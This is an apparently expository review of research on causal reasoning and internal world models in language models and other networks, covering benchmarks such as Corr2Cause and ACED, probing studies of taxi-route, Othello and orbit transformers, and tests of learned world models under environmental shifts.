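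A language model that answers many such questions correctly can reason with a causal model that someone else has supplied. An agent needs this skill to work out the consequences of a described shift. But correct answers aren't evidence that the language model has a causal model of any real illness, since the questions provide the links and all the numbers. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because it may come from an arithmetic mistake.

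### Causal judgements without numbers

Dettki and colleagues left out the probabilities to see what language models assume when a description is incomplete. They tested more than 20 models on 11 judgements about a single structure, in which two independent causes can each produce the same effect. The judgements came from an earlier experiment with 48 students, which used stories about the economy, the weather and society. Without stated probabilities, the answers have no correct values, but they should still be consistent with one another.

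One test of causal reasoning is "explaining away". Suppose a sprinkler runs on half of all days, it rains independently on half of all days, and either one always wets the lawn, which nothing else can wet. If the lawn is wet and it didn't rain, the sprinkler certainly ran. If it did rain, the rain already explains the wet lawn, so the chance that the sprinkler ran is back to 50%. The difference between these two probabilities, here 0.5, measures how strongly one cause explains away the other. People typically show a difference of about 0.1, whereas most of the language models showed a much larger one.

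People's weak explaining away isn't necessarily a mistake. If something unmentioned wets the lawn on half of the days when it would otherwise stay dry, a wet lawn on a rainless day makes it only 67% likely that the sprinkler was on, and the difference shrinks to 0.17. Dettki and colleagues found that people allowed for unmentioned causes, while most language models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. That may be sensible in a puzzle, but it would be risky in a real environment, and the robustness premise includes shifts in hidden causes.

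The researchers then varied the presentation in three ways, creating eight conditions. They replaced meaningful names with random ten-character strings, inserted irrelevant sentences, and asked for a number either immediately or after step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern of judgements barely changed across the conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's pattern varied much more when it had to answer immediately, and step-by-step reasoning made it considerably steadier. Irrelevant text generally did more harm when the names were also meaningless.

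Dettki and colleagues also fitted a small causal Bayesian network to ten of each language model's judgements and used it to predict the eleventh. The predictions were often accurate, especially when the model reasoned step by step. As in Richens and Everitt's method, an outsider reconstructs a causal model from a system's responses. But the prompt had already stated which variables cause which, so the reconstruction shows that the language model followed the stated graph consistently, not that it had learned one from experience.

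### Inferring causes from correlations

Jin and colleagues built Corr2Cause to test whether language models can identify when correlations justify a causal conclusion. A typical item describes a closed system of three variables in which A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The model must then determine whether it follows that A directly causes C.

It does, because this is the pattern from the background section that fits only one graph, in which A and B both point into C. The PC algorithm, a standard method, can find that graph. It links every pair of variables, removes the link between any two that are independent, either overall or once other variables are known, and then works out the directions of the remaining links.

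If A and B were instead correlated but became independent once C was known, three graphs would fit. A directly causes C in only one of them, so the conclusion would no longer follow.

The benchmark contains about 208,000 such items, each with up to six variables. Fewer than a fifth of the conclusions are valid, so a model that always answers "invalid" is right about 85% of the time in the test set. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted conclusions that are valid with the share of valid conclusions that are accepted. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted 48% of the valid conclusions, but only 21% of those it accepted were valid. Its F1 score was 29, compared with 20 for tossing a coin.

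Training on the benchmark greatly improved scores, but they fell sharply when the wording changed. The best trained model, a version of the older language model RoBERTa, reached an F1 score of 95. Its score fell to 55 when Jin and colleagues paraphrased the conclusions, and to 68 when they relabelled the variables in reverse alphabetical order, with A, B and C becoming Z, Y and X. Neither change affects the logic, so the model had evidently learned patterns in the wording in addition to anything it had learned about causes.

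Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, got better results without training. They split each item into the steps of the PC algorithm and gave the model one step at a time, along with its earlier answers. All five models they tested improved, and the results held up when the researchers renamed variables or paraphrased the text. The models could apparently carry out the individual steps but didn't organise them into a reliable procedure on their own.

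Frontier models probably no longer show those failures. Corr2Cause is a set of small deductive problems, and models that solve research-level mathematics should find most of them easy. A high score now would show that a model can work out what a set of correlations implies. An agent in the field also has to collect the data, decide which variables matter and cope with hidden common causes. Corr2Cause does the first two for the model and rules out the third.

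### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues (2023) called language models "causal parrots". Jin and colleagues summarise this as the claim that the models recite causal knowledge from their training data. If thousands of documents state that smoking causes cancer, a model can learn to associate these words without understanding what would happen if people stopped smoking. Its causal answers would then rest on correlations between words.

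But text records interventions as well as passive observations. It includes clinical trials, laboratory reports and forum posts by people who changed a setting and described what happened. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what a learner can work out from associations alone, so it doesn't stop a model from learning about interventions by reading such reports. Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned to experiment in a similar way, from recordings of an expert's experiments. People also learn most causal facts, such as that smoking causes cancer, from others rather than from their own experiments.

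*Better Think Thrice* (2026) gives a more formal version of the parrot argument. It assumes that models train only on factual data, so they learn what happened under the actual conditions and not what would have happened under others. That assumption is right about individual cases, since nobody observes how a treated patient would have done without treatment, but it is too strong as a claim about interventions, because a trial report describes both treated and untreated groups.

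Richens and Everitt's theorem applies regardless of where an agent got its causal information. A model that had memorised every relevant arrow and probability, and could combine them for any described shift, would have a causal world model even if it had copied each fact from a textbook. The parrot objection is therefore most serious when it claims that a model may recite the facts but be unable to combine them in a situation that no document describes.

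A test can separate recall from reasoning by making recall useless or misleading. Invented names make it useless. Gemini 2.5 Pro gives nearly the same judgements about random strings as about interest rates, so it can't be repeating facts about interest rates. By contrast, the performance of models trained on Corr2Cause collapsed after relabelling, which suggests that they relied on recall, though they had memorised phrasing rather than facts about the world. Events that happened after training are a weaker test because general knowledge still helps, just as someone who has never read about a particular flood can guess why the trains stopped.

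Recall can mislead a model when a question contradicts common sense. If the numbers in a question implied that smoking protects against cancer, a model would answer correctly by working from those numbers but incorrectly by reciting the fact that smoking causes cancer.

### Answering questions and repairing systems

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the most informative recent benchmark, requires agents to act in simulated systems such as greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards. The names and units are realistic, but the benchmark assigns causal roles at random, which makes general knowledge unreliable. A setting that any gardener would suspect may have no effect, and the problem may come from an unlikely one.

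ACED has two parts. In ACED-Query, an agent answers causal questions after running experiments or collecting data. The simplest questions have yes-or-no answers and specify what to compare, while harder ones require finding all the causes of a variable, or an action that helps one group without harming another. In ACED-Repair, the agent must find out why a system's output has dropped and then recommend a fix. It can run 15 experiments, with about 25 controls to choose from.

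In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day when the best rate is 25.6. The shortfall causes a hidden nutrient problem, which damages the leaves and cuts the yield. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with yield, but only because both depend on when the crop was planted. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause. Raising irrigation to 25.6 pulses a day increases a typical yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

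The score for a fix is close to a measure of regret:

B = (result of the recommended fix − result of doing nothing) / (result of the best known fix − result of doing nothing)

A harmful fix scores zero. A fix passes if B is at least 0.9, meaning the agent's regret is at most a tenth of the available improvement. In the greenhouse, a fix would have to bring the yield to about 1,005 to pass.

These are some of the results, in percent. The Query columns show each model's best score across three versions of the software around it, and the last column shows how often it recommended a working fix in its first run on 54 systems:

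| Model | Query: simple questions | Query: harder questions | Repair: working fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 91 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 90 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 94 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 77 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92 | 77 | 50 |
| Best scripted procedures | 100 | 96 | 51 |

A high score on causal questions is a poor guide to how well an agent will act. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered nearly all the causal questions correctly but repaired almost nothing, while GPT-6 Astra did worse on the questions and was among the best at repairs.

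Low scores on the questions are also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra got 77% of the harder questions right with software that let it write code in a single loop, but 41% with software that split the work into stages. Its causal knowledge was the same in both cases. An agent limited to four turns may never run the experiment it needs if it wastes one.

The record of each repair shows that the agents' main difficulty was deciding what to try. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a control that affected the cause in 94% of systems, and tried it in a helpful direction in 89%. But it tried a complete working fix in only half of the systems. In the rest, it usually lacked the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, by never testing a relevant control on its own. Once any agent had tried a fix that worked, it recommended that fix 95% of the time.

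As in ARC-AGI-3, lost information also caused some of the failures that looked like poor understanding. By default, agents saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, the share of systems it both fixed and explained correctly rose from 41% to 56%.

A successful repair doesn't prove that an agent understood the system, because the scripted procedure also succeeds by experimenting, like the learner in the clinic. The procedure measures the system once, ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, tests the top three in both directions and adjusts the dose of the best one or two. It has no built-in knowledge of greenhouses and never builds a causal graph. It still fixed 51% of the systems, compared with an average of 53% for GPT-6 Astra over three runs and 13% for setting controls at random.

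Agents often couldn't explain why their fixes worked. Only 55% of working fixes came with a correct account of the mechanism, which had to identify the signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading correlations and the direction of each control's effect. An agent may act on information it can't put into words, but if it found the right dose by trial and error, it may know little more than that the fix works.

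ACED also shows that current agents fall far short of the robustness premise, which would require a working fix, or something close to it, every time. GPT-6 Astra did best on problems where the cause could be reached through a single setting, succeeding in 83% of runs. It did worst, at 6%, on problems where two independent causes had to be fixed together and on those where a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. No model scored above 6% on either type.

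These agents had to discover what had gone wrong, so a failed repair doesn't show that an agent would act badly if it knew the causal structure.

### When agents receive the causal structure

In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) studied agents that work across linked services, such as a shop's payment, stock and delivery systems. They gave the agents causal structure as a list of which parts of a system affect which others.

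Logs from such a shop can mislead a model that only predicts what usually comes next. Suppose a fraud check normally releases both payment and shipment, so that 95% of paid orders ship. If an agent forces a payment through without the check, only 60% ship. A model trained on the logs will still predict 95%, and more logs of the same kind will only confirm it. Song and Cai prove that the expected squared error after the intervention is at least

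δ² = E[(μ_int − μ_obs)²]

where μ_obs is the prediction that the logs support and μ_int is the true average after the intervention. In this example, δ² is 0.35², or about 0.12.

They then compared agents that had only a record of past events with agents that also had a list of causal links, either inferred or known to be correct. They concluded that the lists help when the agent uses structured tools, where each call has explicit requirements, but that agents often ignore them in dialogue and in household tasks described in prose. In one set of customer-service conversations, the lists worsened performance until the researchers added a short instruction to stay focused on the customer's main goal.

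It is plausible that causal links help agents, but the evidence is weak. In the structured tool test, success rose from 3.6% with no causal links to 4.6% with inferred links and 5.7% with correct ones. Those percentages correspond to 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 194 attempts each (582 in total), a difference that could easily be chance. The customer-service results are inconsistent. In one table, success falls from 70% to 45% when agents receive causal links, while in another, with the same average numbers of calls, it rises from 33% to 55%.

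The household tasks give the clearest sign that agents ignored the links. As Song and Cai raised the share of correct links from none to all, the success rates were 30%, 45%, 20%, 35% and 40%. These figures show no visible trend, though margins of error in the study reach about 21 points and could hide a modest benefit.

If an agent chooses the same actions whether the links it was given are right or wrong, an observer can't recover the graph from its choices. This is true even if the agent can repeat on request the whole list of links in its context window. The theorem's procedure infers causal knowledge from decisions, so by that standard the agent hasn't learned the graph.

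## Studies that examined a network's world model and its robustness together

Even if robustness requires a causal model, a network with a good model may still use it badly, as KataGo does. A few studies have measured both a network's internal model and its performance under changed conditions, so they can show whether the two are related.

### A street map learned from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns, and the networks learned to predict the next turn without seeing a map. One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths, and a third on routes that wandered at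 random.

The networks' top choice for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, but checking legality is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four whose columns hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

They therefore devised two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. The distinction test checks whether, after routes that lead to different situations, the network identifies continuations that are legal in only one of them.

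To measure robustness, they added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. These are the results in percent, with the distinction column giving the share of distinguishing continuations that the network recognised:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
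|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 20 | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 5 | 24 | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 50 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 51 |

The network with the most coherent map was also by far the most robust. However, its training may explain both results, because it learned from random routes, which constantly include the kind of turn that a detour forces. It also trained on 91 million routes, compared with 31 million and 2.9 million for the others. Detours are also a limited test of the robustness premise, since they move the taxi but don't change the streets.

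Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the routes generated by the network trained on wandering trips. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they took routes from the real map and added errors at the network's rate, the reconstructed map was much more accurate. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned Manhattan's streets.

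### The same network examined from the inside

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the wandering-trained network and reached the opposite conclusion. They used probes, simple programs that predict a particular fact from that activity. For 99.6% of intersections, a probe detected the taxi there at least 90% of the time. Given an intersection and a legal turn, other probes identified the correct next intersection in 89% of cases.

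The network's main problem was losing track of the taxi's position on this map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and the pattern for the taxi's true position sometimes becomes so weak that a wrong one takes over. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, a combination that is very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, without changing the map, success with detours rose from 63% to 72%.

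The compression test had been misleading for the same reason. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the probe placed both taxis at the correct shared intersection. Attempts to recover a world model from a network's choices alone can therefore underestimate what the network represents. Richens and colleagues had noted this weakness in their own method, and suggested that probes might recover a model that an agent's planning errors obscure.

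Beckmann and colleagues also compared five networks, again with 75% detours:

| Training | Intersections read reliably | Next intersection found | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Wandering, wide network | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Wandering, narrow network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Wandering, narrow network, extra objective | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

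*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds an objective that trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn.

No network with a poor map handled detours well, as one would expect from the theorem. Among the three with good maps, a more accurate map didn't always mean greater robustness. The narrow network trained in the ordinary way had a slightly less accurate map than the wide one but succeeded more often, because it lost track of its position less often. Five networks trained on one city are a small sample, though, and the large gap in the table coincides with a difference in training data.

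### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict its environment almost perfectly without representing the mechanism that produces it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the orbits (R² above 0.9999).

They then applied an "inductive-bias probe", which trains the network on many small new datasets and examines its predictions for cases those datasets leave out. If the network has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should make similar predictions for planets with similar masses, positions and velocities, whatever quantity it is trained to predict. It often made different predictions for nearly identical situations and similar predictions for very different ones.

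Further training on gravitational forces gave the same result. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best fitted the network's force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. They recovered the correct law when they applied the same search to a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

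Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the form of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so it had to learn which labels stood for neighbouring places. They used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). Cutting the input to two positions raised the R² for the force to 0.999, but the probe then read the ellipse less well.

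This follows partly from the design, because a network given only two positions can hardly predict the third without computing the planet's acceleration. The network with the longer history also made better predictions. It could do so without using gravity, because every planet it was given would stay on its ellipse.

A change in the environment could distinguish a network that represents forces from one that only continues the orbit's shape. If a star suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape, and a network that continued the old ellipse would be badly wrong. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks which represent forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. The inductive-bias probe doesn't test it either, because its new questions are about solar systems that still obey the same law.

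### The board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip their opponent's discs. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves and found that a probe could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they edited this internal board, for example by changing the colour of a disc, the network's predicted moves changed to match. This worked even for boards that could never arise in a legal game, so the network can't simply have memorised which moves follow which position.

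Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested two Othello networks from that line of work, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. Both predicted legal moves well, and probes could read the board from both, but only the network trained on synthetic games also did well on the compression and distinction tests. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, that network still produced nearly perfect games, while the championship network failed immediately. As with the taxis, only the stricter tests predicted robustness, and the more robust network had trained on more varied sequences.

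Such a network may still compute the state of the board from many local rules instead of one general rule that covers every line. A local rule might be that if White has just played C4 and already holds E4, a black disc on D4 turns white. According to Vafa and colleagues, a 2024 analysis of an Othello network found "bags of heuristics", or collections of such local rules.

Their own 2025 results are consistent with this. A network they trained further to reproduce the board often got discs wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. It had apparently learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, but not always the whole position. Of the network types they tested, those whose answers followed the board more closely were also better at learning new tasks, such as judging which player had more discs.

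A large enough collection of local rules could satisfy the robustness premise, just as a sufficiently complete lookup table could, but in practice the rules are likely to leave some cases uncovered.

### Larger language models

There is much less evidence about larger language models. Vafa and colleagues tested several of them on seating puzzles. GPT-4, now long superseded, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 21% on the compression test. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed.

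Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied the internal activity of a small Llama 3.2 model as it read sentences like "The cup is above the table". Probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. "Left" and "right" corresponded to nearly opposite directions in the activity, but "in front" and "behind" looked like opposites only after the researchers had reduced it to a few dimensions.

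The probes' success isn't very surprising, because the word "above" is in the sentence. Tehenan and colleagues also used edits and report evidence that the model uses these directions. But they studied only static arrangements of objects, so their results don't show how the model would handle a change in the way objects behave.

Language models also sometimes fail to use a representation they have built from the text in their context window, according to a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues that Beckmann and colleagues cite. The agents that ignored the causal links in their prompts may have had a similar problem.

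### Recovering hidden variables from images

A robot that learns from camera images has to work out which variables matter. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) studied when one training method, LeJEPA, succeeds at this. LeJEPA trains an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. One objective makes the numbers similar for images from neighbouring moments. A second keeps the numbers spread out in a bell curve, so the encoder can't give every image the same numbers.

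Suppose that each hidden variable z follows a normal distribution and changes from one moment to the next by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh random noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. If one of the encoder's numbers is a linear function of z, its values at neighbouring moments have a correlation of ρ. A purely quadratic function has a correlation of ρ², and a cubic one ρ³. For ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. In general, if w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the shares of the number's variance that come from each part, then

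correlation = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

Making neighbouring images as similar as possible removes every nonlinear distortion. Klindt and colleagues proved that the best encoder recovers the hidden variables exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection. Within the class of environments they consider, this guarantee holds only when the variables are normally distributed.

They tested the theory on images of a simulated two-joint arm. When they sampled the joint angles from a normal distribution, so that the images covered the arm's positions evenly in all directions, the encoder recovered the angles with an R² of up to 0.95. When the images came from an agent that had learned to reach for targets, the overall R² never exceeded 0.5.

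The second figure overstates the loss. It measures how well the joint angles predict the encoder's numbers. In the opposite direction, the numbers from the best encoder trained on goal-directed data still predicted each angle with an R² of about 0.8, so the encoder had kept much of the information but distorted it. In the first case, the R² was the same in both directions. The goal-directed data also broke several of the theory's assumptions at once, so the drop may not be due to the pursuit of goals itself.

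Klindt and colleagues also measured how well each encoder supported planning. They planned a movement as a straight line between the encoder's numbers for the start and the goal. The encoder trained on evenly sampled data produced movements about as short as those planned from the true joint angles, while the one trained on goal-directed data produced longer movements. Across all the encoders, those with a higher R² produced shorter movements.

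Here model quality and performance were correlated, but only the starts and goals varied while the arm stayed the same, so this was a task shift. The theory also assumes that the hidden variables change independently of one another, so the encoder has no causal links between them to discover.

### A stress test of current world models

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, a companion paper that shares two authors with the LeJEPA study, changed the environment itself. In their test, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into position. Three learned world models predict the results of possible actions from images, and a planner uses the predictions to choose what to do. One of them, LeWM, builds on the LeJEPA method. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

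| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Background colour | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Agent's colour | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Agent's size | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Agent's shape | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Block's shape | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The background colour doesn't affect how the block moves, so a policy that ignored it would do as well as before. LeWM's regret after this change is therefore at least 45 percentage points. The success rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In the paper's main comparison, which used the same task without any changes, the three models scored 94%, 78% and 92%.

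Maes and colleagues also checked whether bad predictions explained the failures of LeWM and PLDM. They tested four levels of shift, with 256 attempts at each. Prediction errors were larger in less familiar conditions, but the errors in successful and failed attempts largely overlapped. A low average prediction error therefore did not reliably indicate that a plan would work.

Neither paper combines measurements of how well an encoder recovers the hidden variables and how much performance it loses when the background or the block changes. Researchers could compare encoders that recover the variables well and badly to see whether the better ones lose less performance.

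### What probes and edits can establish

A probe can fail even when the network has the information, because the researchers looked in the wrong layer, chose the wrong variables, or assumed a linear pattern when the network stores the information in some other way. A successful probe can also be misleading. In the 2024 taxi study, a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the network trained on shortest routes, but that network's performance collapsed when detours became common.

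Edits are more informative because they show that the network uses what the researchers changed. But Richens and colleagues warn that treating a successful edit as proof of a world model risks circular reasoning. Changing a disc on the Othello network's internal board is like describing a shift to the theorem's policy oracle. The edit counts as successful if the network then chooses moves that suit the new board. The test therefore requires the network to act well under interventions, which is close to the robustness premise. If researchers then cite the same edit as evidence that robust networks have world models, they are using the same behaviour to establish both the robustness and the world model.

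Edits remain useful for finding where a network stores information and what that information affects. Testing the link between the world model and robustness requires measuring the world model in a way that doesn't depend on how the network adapts, and separately testing the network when its environment really changes. The taxi studies come closest, since they used probes to read the network's map and detours to test its navigation. A better test would close some of Manhattan's streets, tell the network which ones, and compare its routes with the best routes still open.
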